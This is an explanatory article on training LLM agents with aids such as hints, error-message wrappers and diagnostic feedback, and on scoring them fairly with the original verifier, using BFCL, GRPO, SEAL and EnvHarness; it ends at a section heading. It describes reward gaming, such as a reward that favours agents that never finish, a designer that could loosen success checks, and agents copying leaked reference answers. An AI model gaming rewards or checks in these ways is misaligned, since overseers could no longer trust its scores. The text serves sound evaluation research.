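# Testing trained agents without their training aids: fixed verifiers, original protocols and fair comparison

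## How agents are trained and scored, and why training adds help

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps. At each step, it takes an action, such as calling a software tool, and reads the result before choosing its next action. Developers improve agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour behind the successful attempts more likely. Many research groups now add help during training, such as advice on how to solve a task or clearer error messages than the tools normally return. Standard tests do not provide this help, so researchers remove it to find out whether the agent has learned to do the tasks. They score the agent with the benchmark's own program and compare it with an agent trained on the same tasks without help.

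### One task: the flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a widely used test of how well language models call software tools. In one task, a user planning a trip asks for the price of an economy flight from Rivermist to Stonebrook, two fictional towns, on 6 October 2026. *SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) records how Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, handled the request. The model guessed the airport codes RVM and STB and called the flight-price tool with them. The tool returned the error "No available route for the given airports." The model then told the user that there was no direct flight.

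Rivermist's airport code is RMS and Stonebrook's is SBK, and another tool on the model's list would have supplied both. The fare between them is 220. Later, the user set a spending limit of 15,400 British pounds. The model stored 15,400 in a field that holds US dollars, instead of converting it to 22,000.

The model is called the *agent*, and its *policy* is the rule by which it picks the next action from what it has seen so far. The *environment* is the software the agent acts in, here a simulated travel service, and every reply from that software, such as the route error, is an *observation*. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the user's first request to the agent's last reply. A *verifier* is the program that checks whether a finished rollout counts as a success, and BFCL's verifier gave the travel rollout a zero. A *benchmark* combines a set of tasks with the environment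 and the verifier.

### The BFCL V3 multi-turn set

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* from functions that experts curated and users contributed. Its third version includes a multi-turn set of 800 examples, in which the user makes several requests in one conversation, all scripted in advance. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, count 84 tools in this set across 8 domains, including a file system, car controls and a travel service.

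The examples fall into four categories of 200 each. In Base, the agent has all the tools and values it needs. In Missing Functions, a necessary tool is unavailable for part of the conversation, and in Missing Parameters, a necessary value is. The flight task belongs to Missing Parameters because the user first asks for a spending limit without naming the amount. In Long Context, the agent has to keep track of the state over a much longer history.

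The 800 examples come from only 200 scenarios, each of which appears once in every category. Hu and colleagues therefore split the set by scenario, 100 for training and 100 for evaluation, so that the agent could not be tested on a scenario it had practised in another category. BFCL's fourth version keeps a multi-turn part of the same size. *TwinCheck* (2026) reports the same four categories of 200 examples each in release 2026.3.23 of the evaluation software.

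Each example comes with reference calls, which are the tool calls its author expects in each turn. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) describes how the verifier keeps two copies of the simulated world, runs the agent's calls in one and the reference calls in the other, and compares them turn by turn. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) gives the exact conditions from the code. The state check requires every public attribute of the agent's copy, such as a budget limit, to equal its counterpart in the reference copy. The response check requires every result that the reference calls returned in that turn to appear among the results the agent has obtained so far, in any order. The verifier does not penalize extra calls as long as the state matches. If the reference calls include a tool call in some turn and the agent makes none, the turn fails.

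The state check suits calls that change something, and the response check suits calls that only look something up. The flight rollout fails both, on different turns. The first turn passes the state check because asking for a fare changes nothing in the travel service, but it fails the response check because the agent never obtained the reference result of 220. The budget turn fails the state check because it leaves 15,400 where the reference copy holds 22,000. An example counts as a success only if every turn passes, so an agent that found the fare but then got the currency wrong would also have scored zero.

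### How GRPO learns from a group of rollouts

So the training algorithm gets one bit of information from a conversation that may run to dozens of calls. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes use of that bit by comparing several rollouts of the same task. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, each 0 or 1, it gives every rollout an *advantage*:

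$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. The update then raises the probability of actions in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage's magnitude. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and usually adds a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model.

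Suppose the agent attempts the flight task 8 times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other outcomes give other weights:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
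| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

GRPO gives a lone success among seven failures a lot of weight, but it weights all the failures in a group equally, whatever went wrong in them. Hu and colleagues point out that it penalizes an invalid argument as much as a wrong final answer.

The problem is in the top and bottom rows. If all 8 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards from that task do not change the policy. The same holds if all 8 succeed, but then the agent has little left to learn. An all-failed group still gets zero advantages under other versions of the formula, such as the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), which leaves out the division by σ.

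How often this happens depends on how hard the task is for the agent. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2026). With groups of 8, 96% contain no success if the agent solves the task 0.5% of the time, 85% if it solves it 2% of the time, and 43% if it solves it 10% of the time. For hard tasks, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the chance of a group with both successes and failures as G times p. At a 2% success rate and a group size of 8, this gives 16%, compared with an exact value of 15%.

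The obvious remedy is to sample more, but the number of rollouts needed rises quickly as the success rate falls. At a 2% success rate, the agent needs 35 rollouts for an even chance of a single success and 114 for a 90% chance. At a success rate of zero, no number is enough. *Max Out GRPO Signal* calls the problems at or near zero the "dead zone". On a hard set of problems, plain GRPO solved only about 35% even with 16 tries at each, so the zone is not small. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a training run on 64,000 prompts with 8 rollouts per prompt. Many of the prompts went through a long stretch of training without one correct rollout, and weaker models had more such prompts.

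An all-failed group can still contain useful information. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight rollouts in which the agent could run code to solve a problem. Four rollouts used up their allowance of 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth hit a limit after one failed call. The other three ran code up to the limit of 8 turns and settled on a program with a flaw in its basic design. GRPO's gradient on this group was zero, although a human tutor would have given different advice for the two sets of failures.

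An agent that rarely succeeds produces few rollouts worth learning from, so its success rate stays low. Lu and colleagues call this a "cold-start" problem on BFCL, and researchers add help during training mainly to solve it.

### Three kinds of training aid

A *training aid* is anything that helps the agent learn but that the benchmark does not supply at test time. The flight task illustrates the main kinds.

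A *hint* gives the agent information about how to solve the task. Here, a mild hint could be a sentence in the prompt advising the agent to look up each town's airport code before asking for a fare. A much stronger hint could fill in the first correct call. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, use fairly mild hints. When most rollouts on a task fail, a second language model reads them with a reference solution and writes a short instruction for that task, and the agent tries again with that instruction. *Max Out GRPO Signal* uses strong hints. It starts the agent with the opening part of a reference solution and adjusts the length of that part to steer the success rate.

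An *interface wrapper* is a layer of software around the environment that changes what the agent sees or may do without changing the environment's own code. In the flight example, a wrapper could state in the tool's description that both airport fields are required and accept only valid airport codes. It could also replace the misleading route error. Lu and colleagues wrote such a replacement for their training environment, where a bad code produces the message "Invalid airport code[s]", followed by advice that another tool can find the code for a city. This advice is close to a hint, and in practice the categories overlap.

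*Diagnostic feedback* identifies the kind of error. Hu and colleagues derive their labels from the verifier's own checks, so the fare turn in the failed rollout is labeled a response mismatch and the budget turn a state mismatch. The agent can receive the label as general advice in later rollouts, such as "resolve the stated prerequisite before retrying". Alternatively, the label can go only to the training algorithm, which then multiplies that rollout's advantage by a larger or smaller factor. This rescaling provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group fails, because the advantages are all zero. To produce a signal, the aid has to change what the agent does so that at least one rollout succeeds.

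Even a modest change in behaviour can sharply reduce the share of groups without a success. If a hint lifts the success rate on the flight task from 2% to 25%, that share falls from 85% to 10%. This doesn't require a more lenient verifier. Su and colleagues and *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* both leave the reward unchanged.

Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist named this general arrangement "learning using privileged information" in a 2009 article. Privileged information is available in training but not at test time. Su and colleagues apply the term to language-model agents, and their examples include reference solutions, hindsight over the agent's own failures and task-specific guidance.

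### Three scores that are easy to confuse

Researchers can score an agent trained with an aid in more than one way. The *aided score* is its success rate with the aid present. The *unaided score* is its success rate with the aid removed, under the benchmark's *original protocol*, which consists of the benchmark's own prompts, tools, limits, settings and verifier, with nothing added. The *matched baseline's score* is the success rate on the same unaided test of a different agent that started from the same model and trained with the same data, budget and reward, but never had the aid.

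An agent can score well with training aids yet learn nothing that helps it once they are removed. On the flight task, an agent might learn to look up airport codes whenever an error message mentions invalid codes. The original environment reports only that no route is available, so the agent never makes the lookup and scores zero, as it did before training. Training with aids can also leave an agent worse than no training. In one comparison, Su and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B to match, without seeing a hint, the word choices it would have made with one. On the standard test of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, that agent completed 7.7% of the tasks unaided. The untrained model completed 15.5%, and the model trained with plain GRPO, the baseline without hints, completed 30.8%.

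Comparing the unaided score with the untrained model's score has the opposite fault, because the gain then includes everything the agent would have learned from ordinary training anyway. On BFCL, Hu and colleagues' trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 161 of the 400 evaluation examples (40.25%) with all aids removed. The untrained model solved 14.00%, so the total gain was 26.25 points. The matched baseline, trained with plain GRPO, reached 30.75%, so ordinary training accounts for 16.75 of those points and the aids for the other 9.50. These figures come from only one training run for each trained agent.

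In a separate run from the same project, using a variant of the method, 54.1% of rollouts in the last twelve training steps succeeded, but the agent had its aids and was working on its training examples. Comparing that figure with the baseline's 30.75% would suggest a gain of more than 23 points, well over double the 9.50-point gain measured when both agents take the same test.

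## Changing what the agent sees while leaving the tasks, tools and verifier alone

A training aid can alter an environment in several places, and the place determines how far the agent's practice differs from its test. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, write an environment as a tuple of six parts:

$$E = (S, A, O, T, R, s_0)$$

S is the set of states the simulated world can be in, A is the set of actions the agent can take, and O is the set of observations it can receive. T is the transition rule, which gives the next state for each state and action. R is the reward, which comes from the verifier, and s₀ is the initial state.

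If developers restore all six parts before the test, the test measures what it always did. If they leave a change in place, the score belongs to a different benchmark. But even a change that they later undo affects what the agent learns:

| Part | In the flight task | Risk if training changes it and the test does not |
|---|---|---|
| S | Everything the travel service can store, such as a budget limit | The agent practises in situations that the test never produces |
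| A | The tool calls and replies the agent may make | The agent relies on a tool the test lacks, or never practises with one it has |
| O | Tool results and error messages | The agent waits for a cue that never comes |
| T | What each call does to the travel service | The agent learns false facts about the tools |
| R | The verifier's 0 or 1 | The agent learns to maximize something other than the test score |
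| s₀ | The bookings and settings at the start | The agent practises an easier or harder version of the task |

Adding text to the observations is one of the milder changes, because the agent's calls still do what they would do in the test and the verifier still checks them the same way. Hu and colleagues' SEAL changes nothing else in the environment. EnvHarness also changes actions, transitions and initial states. Lu and colleagues' Environment Tuning changes error messages and the reward.

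### How SEAL adds to an observation

At turn i, the environment returns its normal observation oᵢ, and SEAL's wrapper attaches up to three kinds of text:

$$\tilde{o}_i = o_i \oplus \phi_{\text{schema}} \oplus \phi_{\text{err}} \oplus \phi_{\text{cap}}$$

The symbol ⊕ means "followed by". The first addition, φ_schema, consists of *schema cues*. A tool's schema is the machine-readable description of its arguments. The cues label each mandatory argument "[required]" and list the allowed values where the schema restricts them to a fixed list. The agent could already find all of this in the schema.

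*Recovery feedback*, φ_err, follows a failed call. If the agent left out an argument, the wrapper returns a message with the argument's name and an instruction to repeat the call. It also flags arguments that the tool does not accept and values of the wrong type. These hints would not fix the flight call, because RVM and STB are the right type of value in the right fields but aren't the towns' codes. SEAL has more general instructions for such cases. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a car's engine will not start until the driver presses the brake. If the verifier's state check fails there, a later round can include advice to meet the stated prerequisite first and to reuse exact values from the tools instead of guessing.

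*Capability cues*, φ_cap, are short rules that address recurring failures. If an agent often calls tools needlessly, the cue is to answer in plain text when no tool fits the request. If it often leaves the environment in the wrong state, the cue is to reread the latest tool results before changing anything.

All the cues are fixed templates, and simple rules choose among them without a language model. Each training round runs 8 rollouts on each of 32 tasks, and a program then labels every turn of the 256 rollouts. The labels determine how much each rollout counts in the current update and which guidance the agent sees in the next round. In the main run on Qwen2.5-7B, the schema cues stayed the same, and only the recovery guidance changed with the labels.

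### Seven labels and a weight for each rollout

The labeling program goes through a list of conditions in order and assigns the first label that applies:

| Order | Label | Condition | Base weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct abstention | The turn needs no tool call, and the agent makes none | 1.8 |
| 1 | Spurious tool call | The turn needs no tool call, but the agent attempts one | 2.0 |
| 2 | Empty turn | The turn needs a tool call, but the agent makes none | 1.5 |
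| 3 | Instance mismatch | The agent's copy of the world and the reference copy contain different sets of objects | 0.6 |
| 4 | State mismatch | The state check fails | 1.0 |
| 5 | Response mismatch | The state check passes, but the response check fails | 0.9 |
| 6 | Pass | Both checks pass | 1.0 |

As a check on the program, an AI assistant labeled 60 turns without seeing the program's answers, and the two agreed on 57.

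The base weights are higher for failures with a clear cause and an obvious repair. SEAL averages the turn weights to get a rollout's weight w, then multiplies the rollout's GRPO advantage by w. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, so each failure has an advantage of −0.58. One failed rollout has two correct abstentions and a state mismatch. Its weight is (1.8 + 1.8 + 1.0) / 3 ≈ 1.53, which changes its advantage to −0.89. Another has two passes and a response mismatch, so its weight is 0.97 and its advantage becomes −0.56. Both rollouts still have a reward of 0, but the update penalizes the first more.

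The weights also adapt during training. For a failure label z with base weight ρ₀(z), the target in each round is

$$\rho^*(z) = \rho_0(z)\,\bigl[1 + p(z)\,(1 - \bar{r}(z))\,c(z)\bigr]$$

Here p(z) is the label's share of all labels, and r̄(z) is the mean reward of the rollouts that contain it. The factor c(z) rises from 0 to 1 as the label's count grows to 32, so rare labels have little influence. SEAL keeps the target between 0.5 and 2.0 and moves the weight a quarter of the way towards it each round. If state mismatches make up 40% of the labels and every rollout with one fails, the target is 1.4, and the weight rises from 1.0 to 1.1 in the first round.

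Every weight is positive, so a success still gets a positive advantage and a failure a negative one. But the weight applies to the whole rollout, including the turns the agent got right. In the example above, the failed rollout has a high weight because of its two *correct* abstentions, and the update then penalizes those abstentions along with the mistake. In a successful rollout, the same weight would reinforce the abstentions.

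Spurious calls cause a similar problem, because a rollout that contains one can still pass BFCL's verifier. The label's weight of 2.0 then reinforces the needless call along with the rest of the rollout. In a separate run on a variant of the method, Hu and colleagues found that the model's total errors fell by over a third while the number of spurious calls stayed about the same. The weighting may be part of the reason, although one run isn't enough to establish that.

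### Stage, Contract and Chain on a mug task

EnvHarness does more than add text. Huang and colleagues explain its three components with a task from ALFWorld, a benchmark of household chores in a text-based world. The agent has to put a clean mug on the desk, and in the original version the mug is in plain sight.

A *Stage* changes the initial state by carrying out some actions before the agent begins. One Stage puts the mug in a drawer and closes it, so that the agent has to search for it. Another washes the mug and leaves the agent only the final steps. Because a Stage uses the environment's ordinary actions, it can only produce situations that an agent could have reached. The verifier still checks for a clean mug on the desk, but if the mug was clean from the start, the developers learn less about the agent from a success.

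A *Contract* changes the interaction. It can change the observations by cutting the description of the room after two sentences, the transitions by blocking the cleaning action unless the agent is holding the mug, or the actions by removing the commands that jump straight to a location.

A *Chain* joins two tasks into one episode. After the mug task, the agent has to heat a potato and put it on the countertop in the same house.

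Huang and colleagues leave most of the design work to a language model called EnvRigger. It reads five rollouts of the agent on the unchanged task, identifies a weakness, writes a Stage or a Contract to target it, and tests the proposal on five new rollouts. It can revise a proposal up to five times. It accepts or rejects each one partly based on the agent's success rate, which should be neither near zero nor near 100%. If EnvRigger could edit the reward, it could reach that range by loosening the success condition, without the agent learning anything.

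The software prevents this by limiting what the designer can submit. A proposal is a list of actions to run before the episode and a Python class with three functions, which can rewrite the agent's action, the environment's response and the observation. A separate call to the benchmark's own evaluation code decides whether the agent succeeded, and none of the three functions rewrites that verdict. However, the environment's response, which the designer may rewrite, also includes a reward field at each step. The components that Huang and colleagues print in full copy this field unchanged.

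Protecting the verifier does not guarantee that the same sequences of actions will succeed, however. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes in open-source software, one Contract inserts a stray space into source and test files whenever the agent edits with the command sed. The same commands could therefore produce a working fix in the original environment and a broken one in training.

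Another Contract falsely reports that the test-running program pytest is missing. A language model used the resulting rollouts to write a "skill", a short piece of advice, about starting pytest from within Python when the normal command fails. In most of these experiments the agent's weights never change, and it takes skills like this one from training into the test instead. This advice probably does little harm where pytest works, but the agent could also learn something worse from a false error message. SEAL avoids this risk because it never replaces a tool's output.

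A Chain changes the success condition itself. Its reward is

$$R' = R_A \wedge R_B$$

which is 1 only if both tasks pass their own verifiers. Suppose an agent completes the mug task 80% of the time and the potato task 50% of the time, independently. It then succeeds on the Chain 40% of the time. In half of the episodes in which the mug ends up clean and on the desk, the original verifier would give a 1, but the agent gets a 0.

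The tasks in a Chain also share one budget of steps, which rewards a different way of working. One skill from a Chain of two programming tasks recommends "good enough" solutions in the first task to save resources for the second. This suits a Chain, but the test has only one task per episode. Consistent with this, skills from Chains alone made agents much quicker on single tasks but no more successful than ordinary skills did.

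Chain is also missing from the automated pipeline, in this case because EnvRigger cannot easily observe the internal states of joined environments. Huang and colleagues study Chain separately, with randomly paired tasks, and all their evaluations use the original tasks.

### The policy-preservation argument

Hu and colleagues prove that SEAL's added text cannot rule out any behaviour that was possible without it. Take any policy π that chooses its actions from the original observations. Now define a policy for the wrapped environment that ignores the additions:

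$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid \tilde{o}_{\le i}) = \pi(a \mid o_{\le i})$$

The subscript ≤ i means all observations up to turn i. This definition works because each wrapped observation begins with the original one, so the new policy can always recover what π would have seen. It then takes each action with the same probability as π. The tools and the verifier never read the added text, so the actions have the same effects and earn the same rewards. Both policies therefore produce the same distribution of rollouts and have the same success rate J. Since this holds for every π, the best achievable success rate cannot fall:

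$$\sup_{\tilde{\pi}} J(\tilde{\pi}) \ge \sup_{\pi} J(\pi)$$

The verifier also accepts exactly the same sequences of calls with and without the wrapper.

The proof assumes an *unrestricted* policy, meaning any rule for turning observations into actions. A real model has a fixed size and may be unable to ignore a line of advice in its prompt. It also has a limited context window. In SEAL's runs, the prompt could hold 8,192 tokens. If added text pushes an original observation out of the window, the agent can no longer recover it. This is most likely to matter in BFCL's Long Context category.

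The wrapper must also only add to what the agent sees. A Contract that shortens the room description doesn't qualify, because no policy can read the missing sentences. The argument also doesn't cover Contracts that block actions or Stages that move the mug, since they change more than the observations. When Lu and colleagues replace the route error with a message about invalid airport codes, the argument applies only if the agent can work out the original message from the new one.

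Most importantly, the result concerns what is possible with the wrapper in place. Suppose one agent always looks up airport codes and succeeds on 50% of flight tasks, with or without cues. Another looks them up only when a cue reminds it, and succeeds on 60% with cues and 5% without. Both policies are possible in the wrapped environment, and training there favours the second. The inequality still holds, even though the second agent will do far worse when tested without cues. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not guarantee performance after the cues are gone. A companion result, which limits how much the choice of cues can reveal about an answer in one round, does not guarantee it either.

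### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Some developers change the reward during training. Even Huang and colleagues added a small penalty for invalid actions when they trained agents with GRPO. Such changes can give the agent more to learn from, but they can also fail badly.

In a well-known 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short line of positions, where each move earns a reward of −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If every forward move also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so an agent that moves back and forth forever can collect more than one that reaches the goal.

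The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′ by action a, the added reward is the change in potential:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If each step towards the goal raises the potential by 3, a step back subtracts an extra 3 from the reward. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without the bonus.

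With this form of added reward, every policy that is optimal in training is also optimal under the original reward, and vice versa. The reason is easiest to see without discounting (γ = 1). Over a rollout with states s₀ to s_H, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. *HarnessMDP* (2026) uses this version for episodes of limited length and proves that every policy's expected return shifts by the same constant. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. This is more useful in practice than a guarantee about the optimal policy alone, because trained agents are rarely optimal.

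Ng and colleagues also proved the converse result that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward may make a suboptimal policy look best, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive factor. The standard guarantee also requires a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that modern training systems often revise their guidance as the agent learns, so the original theorem does not automatically apply to them.

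Potential-based shaping does not change the advantages GRPO computes for the agents discussed here. All the rollouts in a group start from the same state, so shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from each total and from the group's mean. The advantages in an all-failed group therefore stay at zero. Such shaping can help algorithms that assign credit step by step, but GRPO compares only the totals of whole rollouts. To make GRPO learn from an all-failed group, a developer has to give some failures a higher total than others, which the theorem does not cover.

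### A progress reward that can favour the wrong agent

Environment Tuning makes this trade. For most of training, Lu and colleagues replace the 0 or 1 for the whole conversation with the share of turns that pass:

$$R_P = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{state}} \cdot r_t^{\text{exec}}$$

Here T is the number of turns. The two factors are the turn's results, 1 or 0, on the state check and the response check. Consider two agents on a conversation of four turns:

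| Agent | Behaviour | Mean progress reward | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Passes 3 of the 4 turns every time | 0.75 | 0 |
| Uneven | Passes all 4 turns in 60% of attempts and none in the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The progress reward ranks the steady agent higher, even though that agent never completes the task, so GRPO would reinforce its behaviour. Suppose a group of ten rollouts contains five of each behaviour, and three of the uneven ones succeed. Under the progress reward, each steady rollout gets an advantage of +0.21, and the uneven ones average −0.21. Under the verifier's reward, the steady rollouts average −0.65 and the uneven ones average +0.65.

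A potential-based version would avoid the reversal. The potential would be the share of turns passed so far, and it would drop to zero when the conversation ends. In a four-turn conversation, an agent that passes three turns and fails the last would collect 0.25 three times and then lose 0.75, for a total of 0. Environment Tuning, by contrast, never takes the partial credit back. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a potential-based reward in a different setting, where a language model writes a measure of progress and the training algorithm uses it as the potential.

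How much this matters depends on how good the agent can become. An agent that always passes every turn earns 1 under both rewards, so if training can produce one, the two rewards have the same best policy. But they can rank imperfect agents differently, and all the agents trained on BFCL so far are imperfect. The checks reduce the problem somewhat because a wrong state usually persists. An agent that stores 15,400 in the budget field, for example, tends to fail the later turns too until it corrects the number. High partial credit therefore goes mainly to agents that make their state errors late or whose only failure is not looking something up.

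Lu and colleagues had a good reason to accept the risk. Using a binary reward instead made little difference on the Base category, but performance on Missing Functions and Missing Parameters stayed close to zero. Hu and colleagues started from the same model but used different settings, and plain GRPO with a binary reward reached 27% on each of these two categories.

The last stage of Environment Tuning, meant to prepare the agent for the test, removes the improved error messages but keeps the progress reward. The agent therefore trains with the test's observations but not with the test's success condition. Reward could rise during this stage because the agent completes more tasks, or only because it gets through more turns of tasks it still fails.

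## Keeping answers out of the training feedback

BFCL's verifier needs the reference calls to grade an attempt, so any program that turns its results into feedback can access them too. After the failed fare search, a carelessly written program could print the reference calls for that turn, including the correct airport codes, and the agent would only have to copy them.

### Leaks in training and leaks in the test

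When this happens on a training task, the copied calls pass both checks and GRPO makes the copying more likely. The agent may learn to rely on answers in error messages or memorize the calls for that scenario. Neither helps with a new task under the original error messages, so the leak wastes training and tends to lower the unaided score.

Seeing the answer to a test task during training can make an agent's score too high. An agent that had memorized the calls for the flight scenario could pass it in the test without learning to look up an airport code.

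Using separate training and test tasks prevents the inflated score, because the answers to one set don't solve the other, but it doesn't prevent the bad habits, which the agent learns entirely on training tasks. How well it protects the score also depends on how different the two sets are. If a test scenario also involved Rivermist, a memorized airport code could still help.

Separating training tasks from test tasks doesn't help when a test task contains its own answer. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined 199 software issues from a benchmark in which the agent has to find the code to change. In 63 of them (31.7%), the issue text contained the path or name of a file from the reference solution. The rate was 28.6% in 199 control issues, so this seems to be common in software issues rather than specific to the benchmark.

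### SEAL's rule for its cues

In SEAL, a cue may describe a class of error and how to repair it, but it may not contain a reference call, a hidden value or a final answer. In the table below, the middle column paraphrases Hu and colleagues' templates, and the right column gives invented cues that would break the rule.

| Situation | Cue within the rule | Cue that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves out a required argument | Name the argument and ask for the call again | Supply the missing value |
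| The agent converts 13.2 gallons to liters with the wrong tool, which has no "gallon" argument | The tool does not accept "gallon", so use only arguments in its schema | Call the gallon-to-liter tool with 13.2 |
| The agent guesses the airport codes | Reuse exact values from the tools instead of guessing | Rivermist is RMS and Stonebrook is SBK |
| The agent stores the wrong budget | Reread the latest tool results before changing anything | Set the limit to 22,000 |

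Lu and colleagues' improved route error comes closer to revealing the answer than SEAL's templates do, because it points the agent to another tool that can find the code.

The rule covers the text of a cue, but the choice of cue carries information too. SEAL selects its recovery guidance using labels such as "state mismatch", which the program assigns by comparing the agent's work with the reference. An agent that sees the guidance could therefore, in principle, infer something about the answer.

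### How much the choice of template can reveal

Hu and colleagues put an upper limit on this information. Let R be a task's reference calls, hidden values and answer. Let o be everything the agent would see without the wrapper, including the tool schemas, and õ what it sees with the wrapper. A *configuration* ℓ is one complete choice of templates for a round: which cues appear, in what order and where. The set of all configurations is 𝓛. Then

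$$I(R;\tilde{o} \mid o) \;\le\; I(R;\ell \mid o) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid o) \;\le\; \log_2 |\mathcal{L}|$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. H is entropy, the initial uncertainty about a quantity.

Because the templates are fixed, o and ℓ determine õ exactly, so õ adds no information about R beyond what ℓ provides. Since ℓ is a choice among |𝓛| options, it can provide at most log₂|𝓛| bits of information about R.

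Suppose the wrapper has seven optional cues in fixed positions. Each is either on or off, so there are 2⁷ = 128 configurations, and the choice of configuration reveals at most 7 bits per round. If the cues could also appear in any order, there would be 13,700 configurations and the limit would be 13.7 bits.

Seven bits are too few to identify a pair of three-letter airport codes. There are 26⁶, or about 309 million, possible pairs, so identifying one takes 28.2 bits. If all pairs were equally likely, seven bits would improve the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 309 million to at best 1 in 2.4 million. Free text can carry much more information, up to 312 bits in a message of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

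Hu and colleagues nevertheless say that their bound does not rule out leakage. One bit is enough to reveal the answer when only two are possible, such as whether a turn needs a tool call. Information can also add up across rounds. One of their runs lasted 72 rounds, and over that many rounds a limit of 7 bits per round allows 504 bits in total, far more than the airport codes require.

The agent probably received much less than that. In the 72-round run, which used a variant of the method, the changing recovery guidance appeared in only 843 of 18,432 rollouts. SEAL also selects this guidance based on failures that recur across many tasks, so it gives little information about any particular answer.

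### The audit of 60 labels

If SEAL's labels are wrong, the agent gets advice for mistakes it did not make. To check the labels, an AI assistant annotated 60 turns from the same 72-round run, ten for each of the six labels that occurred. It based these first-pass annotations on the dialogue, the calls, the initial state and the execution results. The assistant chose the same label as SEAL on 57 turns and agreed on whether the turn was a failure on 59.

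The three disagreements all involved turns that SEAL had labeled response mismatches, so agreement for that label was only 7 out of 10. These cases can be subtle because an agent that books a flight and cancels it ends with the same empty record as one that never books, even though the two received different results from the tools. A later check of BFCL's rules supported SEAL's label in all three cases, but Hu and colleagues kept the original figure of 57. They describe the result as AI-assisted agreement rather than independent human annotation.

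The audit is evidence that the labels are mostly right, but it doesn't test for leaks, because a correct label can still reveal information about the answer.

### Aids that reveal the solution on purpose

Some aids deliberately break SEAL's rule, including hints that supply the opening of a reference solution. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo and Chethan, 2026) measured the effect of stating the fix explicitly, using a recipe service that rejects faulty requests. One version of the service returns a diagnosis, such as that the recipe needs a specific certified brand of gluten-free flour. Another adds the fix, including the brand's name. On a task with three errors, three language models succeeded in 0 of 9 attempts with the diagnoses alone and in 7 of 9 with the fixes.

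This is a real improvement for a service that will offer its users the same fixes. But if it is used as a training aid, an agent could score high with it and still be unable to find a fix by itself.

A compromise is to show the answer to a teacher but not to the agent. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, had teacher models comment on wrong answers from student models, which got up to ten attempts at each problem. On a set of language puzzles, giving the teacher the answer raised the share of problems solved within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. The teachers were told not to reveal the answer, and a language model judge found leaks in at most 5% of their replies.

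A student can receive nine replies on one problem. At a leak rate of 5% per reply, the chance of at least one leak would be 37% if leaks were independent. Leaks could therefore explain part of the gain.

In *self-distillation*, one copy of a model is given the solution, and another learns to match its word choices without the solution. Su and colleagues used a similar method for the AppWorld agent that ended up worse than the untrained model, which learned from a copy given a hint. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that giving a model the reference solution changes its behaviour at every token, even where it was already right. The review also describes an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a step-by-step critique beat the full solution by 5.27 points. So revealing the whole solution can be less useful as well as riskier.

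### Leaks that developers found in their own environments

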